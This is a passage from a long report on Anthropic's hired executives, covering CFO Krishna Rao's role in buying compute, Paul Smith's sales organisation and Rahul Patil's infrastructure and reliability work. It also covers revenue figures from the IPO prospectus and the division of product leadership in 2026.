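Anthropic can shift capacity between research and customers, and some contracts may allow it to change the capacity it takes. Some of the capacity may never arrive. Anthropic warned investors that its partners might be unable to borrow the money they need to buy chips.

Committing to much less would also have been risky. In the third quarter Anthropic was short of capacity and secured $5 billion of it under short-term commitments. This cost significantly more than capacity under multiyear contracts, and the company named it as a main reason for its $567 million operating loss, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before.

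### Rao's influence on research

"Anthropic’s CFO Wields Power Behind the Scenes", a profile in The Information, described Rao as a key force within the company. Its main example is from 2024, when Anthropic had a cloud computing agreement with Google and Rao began pushing the company to make deals with several chip and cloud providers. The profile cites Byron Deeter, a partner at Bessemer Venture Partners, which owns part of Anthropic. Rao discussed the plan with Deeter, who credits him with seeing that the company could grow faster with more partners.

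Deeter could report what Rao told him, but he was not present when Anthropic's leaders made their decisions. Rao can't have started the relationship with Amazon, because he took up his post about seven months after its first investment, which PYMNTS's *Airbnb Veteran Krishna Rao Joins AI Startup Anthropic as CFO* dated to September 2023. His idea also depended on engineers who could make Claude run on different chips. He probably still had considerable influence, by turning a technical possibility into a purchasing policy and pursuing it harder than the company would have done otherwise.

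Another investor, Gaurav Kapadia, whose firm XN has a large stake in Anthropic, has described Rao's role in the company's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, when it refused to loosen its limits on the use of its models in combat. Rao took the calls from shareholders who wanted Anthropic to give in. Kapadia told Bloomberg that Rao had been "a great firewall" between those shareholders and the company. On this account Rao protected the decision, but there is no suggestion that he made it. Both named witnesses are investors, who deal with the finance chief more than with most of his colleagues, so they may overestimate his importance.

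His work on compute gives him a better claim to influence over research. Anthropic must order chips long in advance, so when Rao's team chooses which growth scenario to buy for, it also helps decide how large the company's future experiments can be. Rao is also involved in dividing up the capacity. He told the podcast that each team explains what it would do with more compute, and the group then openly discusses the return on investment. A finance chief is well placed in such a discussion, perhaps more so than a researcher with an interesting but unprofitable idea.

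Before they hired Rao, the founders had already decided that Anthropic needed huge amounts of compute. They had originally bet on training large models, and Brown explained to Rao where the models and the compute behind them were heading. Anthropic also guarantees a minimum amount of capacity for model development, even when this makes it harder to serve customers. Rao said that the company could earn billions of dollars by selling the capacity its employees use, but prefers to let them keep it so that they can work faster. He defends these choices, which put research ahead of immediate revenue.

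Rao did not say how high the minimum is or who set it. The best test of his power would be a case in which the founders wanted to buy more than he thought the company could afford, but no such case is public. His forecasting record would not help him in such a dispute, since he says Dario Amodei's higher predictions have usually been more accurate.

The available evidence suggests that Rao has a large say in how much computing capacity Anthropic buys, when, and from whom, but much less in how researchers use it. The contracts he negotiates could eventually restrict the founders too. If they conclude in 2029 that good research needs fewer chips than they expected, Anthropic will still owe its suppliers for the chips it ordered.

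## Paul Smith and the building of a sales organisation, 2025 to 2026

On 15 July 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that Paul Smith would become its first chief commercial officer later that year. He had spent more than 30 years in business software, at Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow. Unlike Krieger, who was best known for a consumer app, Smith had made his career in the market where Anthropic earned most of its money.

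Smith worked for more than eight years at Salesforce, which makes software for managing customers, and was running its UK business when he left. In mid-2020 he joined ServiceNow, whose software large organisations use to run internal services such as IT support, as president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. He rose to run its sales worldwide. According to CRN's *ServiceNow’s Paul Smith Stepping Down, Paul Fipps Taking Over*, he resigned in April 2025 but agreed to advise the company until 30 September at the latest. This probably explains why he did not start at Anthropic straight away. The head of a consultancy that worked with ServiceNow told CRN that Smith had been extraordinarily good at "bridging the gap" between the company, its customers and its partners.

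Anthropic's announcement did not say who had led sales until then, what that person would do next, or who would manage Smith. Daniela Amodei, speaking for the company, said he would "strengthen our commercial organization", so he was joining an existing sales team. She was probably his manager, since she was the founder in charge of the business side. If so, Smith took over part of her work while reporting to her.

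Smith has been less prominent than the other hired executives. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) included Rao, Patil, Vora and the chief information security officer, but not him. A journalist's list is weak evidence of who has authority inside a company, but it was odd to omit the head of sales when Anthropic's run-rate revenue had just passed $30 billion.

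### How customers buy Claude

A programmer can open an account with Anthropic, pay by card and start using Claude without speaking to a salesperson. Anthropic charges for each token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, gives the price of one model, Sonnet 5.5, as $2 per million tokens that it reads and $10 per million that it writes. A request with 100,000 tokens of computer code and a reply of 10,000 tokens costs 30 cents. A company whose software sends 1,000 such requests a day can become a large customer, spending $109,500 a year, without anyone negotiating a contract.

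Large organisations usually buy software more slowly. At a bank, for example, the lawyers, security staff and purchasing department may all have to approve a new supplier. Software companies assign such customers an account team, with a salesperson who gets to know the organisation and engineers who help fit the product to its systems. They also recruit consultancies to recommend or resell the software, install it and train the customer's staff.

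Enterprise software companies also typically start with a general product and then adapt it to one industry after another, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic follows enterprise software industry playbook, hires Smith as commercial chief*. After a big customer in an industry buys it, others often follow. At ServiceNow, Smith had overseen expansions into financial services, telecommunications and the public sector.

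Many companies buy Claude through a cloud provider because they already have a contract with Amazon or Google and can add Claude to the same bill. *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard, put these sales at $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47% of Anthropic's revenue, up from 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million in fees, roughly 16 cents per dollar of sales.

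Anthropic had access to the sales forces of Amazon and Google, two of the world's largest, well before it hired Smith. The arrangement also has disadvantages, because both companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, offer competing models, and collect much of its revenue.

### Regional managers and partners

Later in 2025 Anthropic hired Chris Ciauri as managing director of international business. He had run Salesforce's EMEA business, whose sales grew from under $200 million to more than $3 billion during his ten years at the company. He was then president of Google Cloud in the same region and chief executive of Unily, a workplace software company. Smith had run Salesforce's UK business, which was part of Ciauri's region, so the two had probably worked together.

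Anthropic described Ciauri as joining Smith's "international leadership group". The other members were Guillaume Princen, head of EMEA, Hidetoshi Tojo, head of Japan, and Kate Jensen, head of the Americas. The company planned more than 100 new jobs in Dublin and London and was opening its first Asian office, in Tokyo. Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025), another Reuters report, also mentions a Bengaluru office planned for 2026. Anthropic also planned to triple its international workforce in 2025 and expand fivefold its applied AI team, which helps customers use the models.

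Anthropic had a good commercial reason to expand abroad. Nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, but American customers accounted for almost two thirds of revenue in 2025. Most revenue comes from businesses, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that many people abroad used Claude without their employers paying much for it. Anthropic already had some important foreign customers, including Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the European Parliament and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. It named them when it announced Ciauri's appointment, so he can't have recruited them.

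In March 2026 Anthropic committed $100 million to its Claude Partner Network, a programme for consultancies and other firms that help customers adopt Claude, and introduced a certification scheme. The money pays for training, technical support and joint marketing, according to Sacra. In July, Haranas (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* that the network had more than 100 partners, including Accenture, Cognizant, Slalom and Caylent. Caylent had set up a separate business unit for Anthropic work.

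Some of the largest consultancies are customers as well as partners. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. PwC uses it internally and in client work, and reported cutting one insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. A consultancy with such results from its own projects can sell Claude more convincingly than Anthropic's staff could.

Partnerships were part of Smith's job, though it is unclear whether he designed the programme or inherited the idea. Its $100 million budget was small for a company of Anthropic's size, and less than a third of what Anthropic had paid Amazon and Google in sales fees the year before.

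### Revenue and customers

The prospectus gave the first official figures for Anthropic's yearly revenue, which was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*. Revenue grew about ninefold in 2024, when Anthropic had no chief commercial officer, and about twelvefold in 2025, when it had one for only the last few months. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of the same period in 2025.

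Quarterly figures show more clearly what happened after Smith arrived. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* gives revenue for the first half of 2025, and ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives it for the third quarter. Revenue for the first and last quarters of 2025 is calculated by subtraction. The 2026 figures come from Sacra.

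| Quarter | Revenue | Growth from previous quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January to March 2025 | $376 million | |
| April to June 2025 | $787 million | 109% |
| July to September 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% |
| October to December 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

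The number of large customers also rose steeply. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them brought in at least $1 million, and around 250 at least $10 million. Sacra puts the revenue from customers above the $100,000 line at $26.1 billion, or 74% of the total, an average of about $2.2 million each.

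The remaining 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, who spent around $230 each, close to the price of a year's individual subscription at $20 a month. Most sign up by themselves, so account teams have little contact with them.

### What the sales hires can explain

Anthropic was already growing very fast before Smith's appointment. Its run-rate revenue was $87 million at the start of 2024 and about $1 billion a year later, according to Anthropic (2025). Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* reported that it reached $2 billion at the end of March 2025 and $3 billion at the end of May. An investor who had studied the initial public offerings of more than 200 software companies said that none had ever grown so quickly. Snowflake, a data company with a large sales force, took six quarters to go from $1 billion to $2 billion.

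The Decoder's *Anthropic triples revenue to $3 billion* attributed the rise to demand from businesses, especially for help writing software. Claude Code contributed to the rise, and its revenue had grown more than fivefold in the two months before Anthropic announced Smith's appointment.

In October 2025 Claude Code's run-rate revenue was nearly $1 billion, about a seventh of Anthropic's total. By February 2026 it had passed $2.5 billion, an analyst said in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Coding as a whole contributed more than Claude Code, because Anthropic also sells its models to companies that make competing programming tools, such as Cursor. Two customers, which Anthropic did not name, each provided about $550 million in 2025, or 12% of revenue.

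Anthropic's own forecasts provide a rough test of the sales hires' effect on revenue. In October 2025, after hiring Smith and Ciauri and while planning to expand their staff, the company expected run-rate revenue of $20 billion at the end of 2026, or $26 billion in the best case, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Run-rate revenue passed $30 billion in April 2026 and reached about $80 billion by the end of October, by Sacra's estimate. Anthropic presumably allowed for the new managers' work in its forecasts. The managers may have done better than expected, but this is unlikely to explain revenue three times as high as the best case.

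The timing of the growth does not fit a sales explanation well either. Smith's first full quarter was probably the last one of 2025, when growth slowed to 48%. That is weak evidence about his performance, because large contracts take months to arrange. Growth rose sharply in early 2026. Anthropic announced the partner programme only in March, too late to have added much to first-quarter growth, but it had released Claude Cowork, which applies the methods of Claude Code to office work, in January. In the prospectus, Anthropic lists both products among the causes of its growth.

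Existing customers contributed most of the increase. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. If that figure covers all customers, existing ones provided about $24 billion of the latest year's $35 billion in revenue, and new customers provided the rest. This is a rough estimate, because Anthropic may calculate retention for only some customers.

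Given such a high rate, some of the 11,900 large customers may be existing customers that increased their spending. A business that spent $12,000 in one year and nine times as much in the next would have crossed the $100,000 line. Account teams try to persuade existing customers to buy more, but spending can also rise without persuasion when customers use AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent may call the model many times while it reads files, edits them and tests the result.

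Anthropic's growth slowed again in the third quarter of 2026, when its sales organisation was presumably larger than ever. Nolan (2026) reported the slowdown and a return to operating losses in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributed the slowdown mainly to the models, saying that users had disliked several versions of Opus, Anthropic's Fable model had raised concerns about data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

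Other causes probably contributed. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million, and that growth would have been around 52% without them. The company was also short of computing capacity, which sales staff could do little about. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raised the possibility that demand for Claude Code and other products was nearing saturation. If so, the sales staff would matter more in future, because Anthropic could no longer rely on customers to come to it.

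The best evidence of the sales organisation's effect is the range of products that large customers use. The share of customers above the $100,000 line using both the developer platform and at least one of Anthropic's own applications rose from around 30% in the last quarter of 2025 to more than half by the third quarter of 2026. An account team can increase this share by introducing a company's programmers and office staff to different products, although new products such as Cowork would have helped anyway.

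Some large companies would probably also have bought less, or later, without someone to answer their questions about security and contracts. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that the number of customers spending more than $1 million a year rose from 500 to over 1,000 between February and early April 2026. Smith's staff must have handled many of these accounts, even if they did not create the demand.

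Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* notes that 5% to 7% of revenue in 2026 came from customers who broke Anthropic's terms of service, probably including rival laboratories that trained their models on Claude's answers. That amounts to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion over nine months.

### The comparison with enterprise software

Constellation Research saw Smith's appointment as a sign that Anthropic was following the methods of Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow and Microsoft. It cited Claude for Financial Services, which Anthropic launched at about the same time, a version of Claude for education, and a contract with the US Department of Defense. It expected more industry products and a larger sales force. Anthropic later offered versions of Claude for healthcare, law and the life sciences, and built a network of consultancies much like those of older software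 companies.

The first industry versions appeared before Smith started work, so he did not introduce the strategy. When Daniela Amodei announced his appointment, she said Anthropic had concentrated "from the beginning" on systems that businesses could trust. Executives often describe past decisions as more consistent than they were, but her account matches what Krieger found when he arrived in 2024. The founders seem to have chosen the market before hiring someone who knew how to sell to it.

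Anthropic also makes money differently from a typical enterprise software company, which sells subscriptions for a fixed period, often several years. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of its revenue depended on how much customers used the models, and 21% came from subscriptions. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than its revenue for the previous three months. The analyst in Morningstar called its revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

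Anthropic could therefore lose a lot of revenue if a few customers left. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, reported that five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in those nine months, and that many customers could reduce or cancel their spending at any time. Long contracts at ServiceNow would have given Smith some protection if a product fell behind its rivals. He depends much more on the quality of the next model at Anthropic, and he has no authority over the researchers who make it.

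Anthropic still earns fairly little from each ordinary office worker, the usual customer for enterprise software. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that people who use Claude's enterprise plan for work other than coding spend less than $75 a month on average. A company would need more than 110 such users to spend $100,000 a year, an amount that a single busy program can reach through the developer platform.

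Anthropic can also lose some of its existing business by selling industry versions of Claude, because many of its customers build specialised products on the model. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal, according to a November 2026 Forbes report cited by Sacra.

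## Rahul Patil and the infrastructure executives, 2025 to 2026

Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use Claude, so the company loses sales whenever the service fails or runs short of capacity. In October 2025 it put Rahul Patil, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, in charge of preventing these problems. Patil took the same title at Anthropic, replacing co-founder Sam McCandlish, who became chief architect.

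TechCrunch reported the change on 2 October. Aaj Tak's *कौन हैं राहुल पाटिल?* dates Anthropic's announcement to 7 October. According to Financial Express, both men report to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Unlike Krieger, Rao and Smith, Patil took over his title from a founder, McCandlish. Patil's appointment therefore looks like the clearest transfer of authority to a hired manager, although McCandlish kept control of model training, the technical work that most determines what Anthropic can build.

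### Patil's experience

Patil grew up in Bengaluru and studied computer science there before moving to the United States, where he earned a master's degree and an MBA. He worked at Amazon Web Services on Kinesis, a system for handling large amounts of data as it arrives. He later held senior posts at Microsoft and in Oracle's cloud business.

Stripe processes more than a trillion dollars of payments a year, or about $1.9 million a minute, so a ten-minute failure at an average time of day could hold up about $19 million of its customers' sales. Working at Stripe was good preparation for running a service that other businesses depend on. Nothing in Patil's published career history suggests he had trained large AI models.

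Financial Express puts Patil's time at Stripe at more than five years, so he probably arrived after Daniela Amodei left the company in 2018.

### Usage limits and faults in 2025

Anthropic was struggling to keep up with demand for Claude Code in the summer of 2025. On 28 July it announced weekly limits for subscribers, who pay a fixed monthly price, in addition to the existing limits that reset every five hours. From 28 August, people on the $200 plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4, and 24 to 40 hours of Opus 4, a more capable and expensive model.

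A week has 168 hours, so the higher figures make sense only for people who run several copies of Claude Code at once. Anthropic said that some subscribers left it running day and night, while others shared or resold their accounts. One subscriber had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the models on a $200 plan. The company expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. TechCrunch noted that Anthropic's status page showed at least seven partial or major outages of Claude Code in the previous month.

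Claude's answers then got worse for some users. On 17 September Anthropic published a technical explanation of three errors that had affected the service since August. One sent some requests to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers made it more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

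The third error affected how Claude generated text. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token, then picks from the most likely ones. A fault in the software for Google's chips sometimes made the system discard the most likely token.

Running Claude on three companies' chips gives Rao a choice of suppliers, but engineers have to get equally good answers from three kinds of machine. The errors had different symptoms on different machines, which made them harder to diagnose. Anthropic's usual tests missed them, and its privacy rules limited how far engineers could examine customers' conversations.

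McCandlish was chief technology officer throughout, but Anthropic did not publicly blame him. It named his successor about two weeks after explaining the errors. Filling such a senior post usually takes months, so Anthropic had probably begun looking before the errors appeared. The shortage of capacity is a more plausible reason for the search.

### Making Claude more reliable

Anthropic told developers that Patil's appointment signalled its commitment to "reliability at scale". By then it had more than 300,000 business customers, for whom small differences in reliability matter. A service that works 99% of the time is down for more than seven hours in a 30-day month, while one that works 99.9% of the time is down for 43 minutes.

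Failures are a particular problem for AI agents because a single task can involve hundreds of requests to the model. If one request in a thousand fails, a task with 200 requests has an 18% chance of at least one failure. The whole task may stop unless the software retries the failed request.

Patil described this sort of work at an Anthropic event in Bengaluru in February 2026. He said some developers want only "tokens in, tokens out", while others also want Anthropic to supply the systems around an agent. *Anthropic positioning its AI systems for enterprise work, agent infrastructure*, in The New Indian Express, reported that these systems must retain context, retry failed steps, and recognise when to finish a task or ask the customer a question.

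At Stripe, Patil had argued that engineers should plan for failure from the start. "Every system fails. It's not if, but how," he told Fortune India, in an interview that Financial Express quotes. One way is to let one data centre take over when another breaks down. If two centres each work 99% of the time and fail independently, both will be down at once for about four minutes a month. But each must be able to handle all the work alone. A company short of chips can't easily keep half of them in reserve, so Patil needed more capacity as well as better engineering.

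His performance is hard to judge. Anthropic was still paying extra for short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, a year after hiring him. But its revenue was about 12 times as high as in the same quarter of 2025, so the service must have been handling far more work. In November 2026, Financial Express still treated reliability as something Anthropic had to prove to investors.

### How Patil and McCandlish divided the work

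The table shows the division that Anthropic announced in October 2025, with a short explanation of each area.

| Area | In charge | What the work involves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product engineering | Patil | Building Claude's apps and developer tools |
| Compute and infrastructure | Patil | Running the chips, networks and software that Claude needs |
| Inference | Patil | Running trained models to answer requests |
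| Data science | Patil | Analysing how people use the products and how well they work |
| Security | Patil | Protecting the models, company systems and customer data |
| Pre-training | McCandlish | The first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text |
| Reinforcement learning infrastructure | McCandlish | Systems for a later stage, in which a model learns by attempting tasks |
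| Research productivity | McCandlish | Helping researchers run experiments faster |

Krieger was responsible for product engineering when he joined in 2024. Anthropic did not say whether he still had that responsibility in October 2025. If he did, Patil took over work from both a founder and another hired manager. Patil also works closely with Krieger's successor, Ami Vora.

TechCrunch reported that Anthropic wanted its product engineers to work more closely with the infrastructure and inference teams. Someone designing a feature that calls the model 50 times for each user, for example, needs to know whether there will be enough chips to run it. Patil now led all three groups and could settle such questions himself.

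Vitaly Gudanets, who had led security efforts at Netflix, became Anthropic's chief information security officer in September 2025, according to Observer. He presumably reports to Patil, whose organisation includes security.

McCandlish already led pre-training, and the change added two more areas of research support to his job. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever worked. The model has to run many times to make these attempts, so reinforcement learning also needs fast inference. McCandlish's and Patil's teams therefore have to work together on some of the same technical problems.

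Patil's job was smaller than McCandlish's had been because it no longer included pre-training. He had broad authority over how Anthropic built and ran its products, but his published duties did not include deciding which model to train next.

Patil may still affect when training starts. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Patil's organisation is responsible for security, so McCandlish's teams may sometimes have to wait for it to finish. It is unclear what part either man played in that delay.

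### The infrastructure hires of 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a plan to spend $50 billion on data centres in the United States, starting in Texas and New York. When it rents capacity from Amazon or Google, those companies deal with the land, buildings and electricity. Anthropic needed people who could do the same for its own data centres.

In February 2026 Anthropic hired Tim Hughes as head of energy, leasing and land. He had spent more than eight years in data centre jobs at Meta before moving in 2019 to Stack Infrastructure, which builds data centres for large technology companies, and was its chief development officer when he left. Haranas reported that Hughes is responsible for securing sites, leases and power at Anthropic. Power is often the hardest of these to find, because a data centre that draws one gigawatt continuously uses about as much electricity as 800,000 American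 homes.

Eric Boyd, the most senior of the new infrastructure managers, became head of infrastructure on 7 April 2026, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Poaches Microsoft Executive to Lead Infrastructure* (2026). News of his departure from Microsoft had come out a week earlier, according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Hires Microsoft AI Executive*.

Boyd had joined Microsoft in 2009 to manage advertising development for its search engine, Bing. He became president of Microsoft's AI platform in 2015, according to Haranas, and three years later took charge of the AI team at Azure, the company's cloud business. More than 1,500 people worked under him there.

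Eric Boyd already knew some of Anthropic's technical needs. At Microsoft, he had overseen the hardware and software engineering that supported both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on Azure, according to Redmondmag's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft Azure AI Executive Eric Boyd as Infrastructure Chief* (2026). In the announcement quoted by CRN's *Anthropic Taps Microsoft Azure AI Veteran For Infrastructure Role*, Boyd mentioned the impact of Claude Code over the previous six months, especially the last two. Rapid growth in Claude Code's use was one of the main reasons Anthropic needed him.

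Patil said that Boyd would build and expand infrastructure for research and products, and that Boyd's experience would help Anthropic "meet record demand", according to Fierce Network's *Anthropic snags Microsoft exec as new infrastructure chief* (2026). Patil's job already included infrastructure, so Boyd almost certainly reports to him.

McCandlish's researchers therefore depend on systems that a hired manager runs. If a group of machines breaks down while both a training run and a rush of customer requests need it, one of them has to wait. Patil and Boyd could strongly influence which one, because their engineers know best what will work and how soon. But they probably can't favour customers every time, because Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of capacity for model development.

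Ross Nordeen, a co-founder of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, joined Anthropic in May 2026 to "focus on compute". He had previously built supercomputing capacity at Tesla, where his work ranged from chips to the software that manages large groups of machines. When he announced his move, he praised xAI for adding a huge amount of computing capacity quickly, which Anthropic also needed to do.

Nordeen is a member of the technical staff. That title is a poor guide to his seniority, since Mint's profile of the founders gave Christopher Olah the same one. But unlike Boyd and Hughes, he is not known to manage a department, so he is better described as a senior specialist than as an outside executive.

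### Tom Brown and the supply of computing capacity

Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, is its chief compute officer. His job overlaps with Patil's, because Anthropic named compute among Patil's duties in October 2025.

The prospectus makes Brown's job clearer. He leads the technical work of securing, expanding and efficiently using Anthropic's computing resources, according to iefimerida's *Πόσο πλούσιοι θα γίνουν οι 7 συνιδρυτές της Anthropic*. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO* describes him more narrowly as overseeing the infrastructure used to train models.

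Patil hired Boyd to build infrastructure for both research and customers, which suggests that Brown plans and obtains capacity for the whole company and Patil's engineers run it. If Mint is right, Brown might instead provide the machines for research and Patil those for customers, but that seems less likely. Brown and Patil probably share responsibility for efficiency, since it depends on both which chips Anthropic buys and how well its software uses them.

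Their job descriptions suggest how these people might work together on a new data centre. Brown would estimate how much capacity Anthropic needs and which chips would suit it. Rao's finance team would work out what the company could afford and negotiate the contracts. Hughes would find a site with enough electricity. Once the machines were in place, Boyd's engineers would connect them and keep them running. Patil's inference team could then use some of them to answer customers' requests, while McCandlish's researchers used others to train the next model. Several of these steps would happen at once, since it would make little sense to order chips without knowing which site could power them.

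Brown is well qualified to speak for the researchers in these decisions. At OpenAI he was responsible for engineering GPT-3. According to iefimerida, the prospectus also credits him and Dario Amodei with inventing deep reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's outputs, and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. Developers later used it to turn language models into assistants such as Claude.

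Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing and infrastructure rose from 50 cents in the first half of 2025 to $1.82 in the first half of 2026. Revenue grew from $1.16 billion to $16.3 billion between those periods, while computing and infrastructure spending grew from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion.

Brown and Patil's teams must have done a good deal to make the models cheaper to run, because Anthropic handled much more work without its costs rising nearly as fast as its revenue. But they can't take all the credit. Training a model costs about the same however many companies use it, so selling more spreads that cost. Prices and the mix of products also changed.

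Patil, Boyd and Hughes, all hired from outside, run a large organisation, but the founders have kept a strong position in computing. Brown has a say in how much capacity Anthropic obtains, and McCandlish controls the most important research that uses it.

### Was McCandlish pushed aside?

In October 2025, McCandlish gave up responsibility for product engineering, customer-facing systems and security, along with a title that outsiders often take to mean the most senior technical job in a company. He had held that title during that summer's shortages and faults. The change could be read as a demotion, partly because Anthropic's announcement was mostly about Patil and mentioned McCandlish only near the end.

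The other founders probably still trusted his technical judgement, since they left him in charge of pre-training. A serious mistake there can waste months of work on thousands of chips, and every later stage of training builds on the result. They also gave him more research work, and he still reported to Daniela Amodei.

At OpenAI, McCandlish and Jared Kaplan led a 2020 study of scaling laws, which found that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, training data and computing power. That research is much closer to McCandlish's new job as chief architect than to keeping a service running for 300,000 businesses.

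McCandlish had also given up another post a year earlier, when Kaplan replaced him as responsible scaling officer. Because Kaplan is a founder, that change did not make room for a hired manager. In about 12 months, McCandlish went from holding a safety post, running engineering and leading pre-training to working almost entirely on training and research. He may have wanted this, but no public statement from him confirms or denies it.

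Financial Express reported that McCandlish was still chief architect in November 2026, more than a year after the change. He is also a member of the company through which the founders hold their special voting share. Each continuing founder has one vote there, so his counts as much as Dario Amodei's. The founders made this arrangement for the listing, after he had stopped being chief technology officer, which suggests that he had kept his standing among them. Financial Express lists his holding at 243.4 million shares, worth about $20.2 billion at the offer price, but this is weaker evidence of his standing because founders usually receive most of their shares long before a change like this.

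His work is difficult to judge from the models because hundreds of people contribute to them and there is no public record of his part. Boyd called Fable 5 "a step change forward" after using it for two months, but he was praising his employer's product. Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos by April 2026, although pre-training for it may have begun before McCandlish changed jobs.

Haranas reported that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May 2026 and said he would build a new pre-training team. Karpathy is a researcher, and his arrival did not put an outside manager in charge of training. It might have reduced McCandlish's role if the new team was independent of McCandlish, but it is not clear whom Karpathy reports to.

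The change probably freed McCandlish for research more than it pushed him aside. It also helped the company, which needed someone to run its engineering full time, preferably someone who had done so at this scale before. McCandlish could hardly do that while leading the training of new models.

### Who held the posts at the end of 2026

The table gives the latest report found for each person. No change had come to light by December 2026.

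| Person | Post at Anthropic | Previous post | Latest report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahul Patil | Chief technology officer | Chief technology officer, Stripe | 18 November 2026 |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | Chief technology officer, Anthropic | November 2026 |
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | Head of research engineering, OpenAI | 27 October 2026 |
| Eric Boyd | Head of infrastructure | President of AI platform, Microsoft | July 2026 |
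| Tim Hughes | Head of energy, leasing and land | Chief development officer, Stack Infrastructure | July 2026 |
| Ross Nordeen | Member of technical staff | Co-founder, xAI | July 2026 |

Patil does not seem to have the same formal status as Rao. Financial Express searched the prospectus for people of Indian origin and discussed the pay of Rao, the director Vas Narasimhan and the trustee Neil Buddy Shah. Its later article on shareholdings again covered Rao and Narasimhan but not Patil. Financial Express had published a long profile of Patil between the two articles, so it would probably have included him if it had found his pay or shares in the prospectus.

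A company going public must disclose the pay and holdings of its directors and certain top officers. Anthropic apparently did not count its chief technology officer among those officers, though he ran engineering for a business with $17 billion in quarterly revenue.

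## Ami Vora and the division of product leadership in 2026

On 13 January 2026 Anthropic announced that Mike Krieger was leaving the product organisation to build experimental products in Labs with Ben Mann. Ami Vora, who had joined in December 2025, took over the product organisation. Anthropic said she would work closely with Rahul Patil, the chief technology officer, to expand the products that millions of people already used.

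Unlike Krieger, Rao, Smith and Patil, Vora succeeded another hired manager.

### Vora's career

Vora studied computer science at Harvard and started her career at Microsoft, where she built tools for software developers. She joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2007 and stayed for 15 years. The *Proxy Statement* (2026) of Datadog, a cloud monitoring company whose board she sits on, lists her jobs at Facebook as director at Instagram, vice president of product for the advertising business, and vice president of product and design at WhatsApp. Krieger also worked at Facebook, from 2012 to 2018, so they may have known each other long before Anthropic hired her.

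After leaving Meta, Vora became chief product officer of Faire, an online marketplace where shops buy wholesale goods from independent brands, in November 2022. She left Faire in December 2024, and Datadog lists no executive job for her in the following year. She joined Datadog's board in September 2025 and joined Anthropic that December.

When Vora joined Datadog's board, its chief executive, Olivier Pomel, praised her record of developing products "for billions of users". She also knew business customers, since advertisers paid for one of her products at Meta and shops bought their stock through Faire. Published accounts of her career do not mention training AI models.

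### Chief product officer or head of product?

Anthropic did not give Vora a title in its January announcement. Field (2026), in *Anthropic shakes up C-suite to expand its internal incubator*, reported that she was already "head of product" and would take over Krieger's duties. The next day, eWeek's *Anthropic Makes Leadership Changes for Labs Expansion* (2026) also called her head of product. That spring, Observer wrote that Anthropic had quickly promoted her from head of product to chief product officer.

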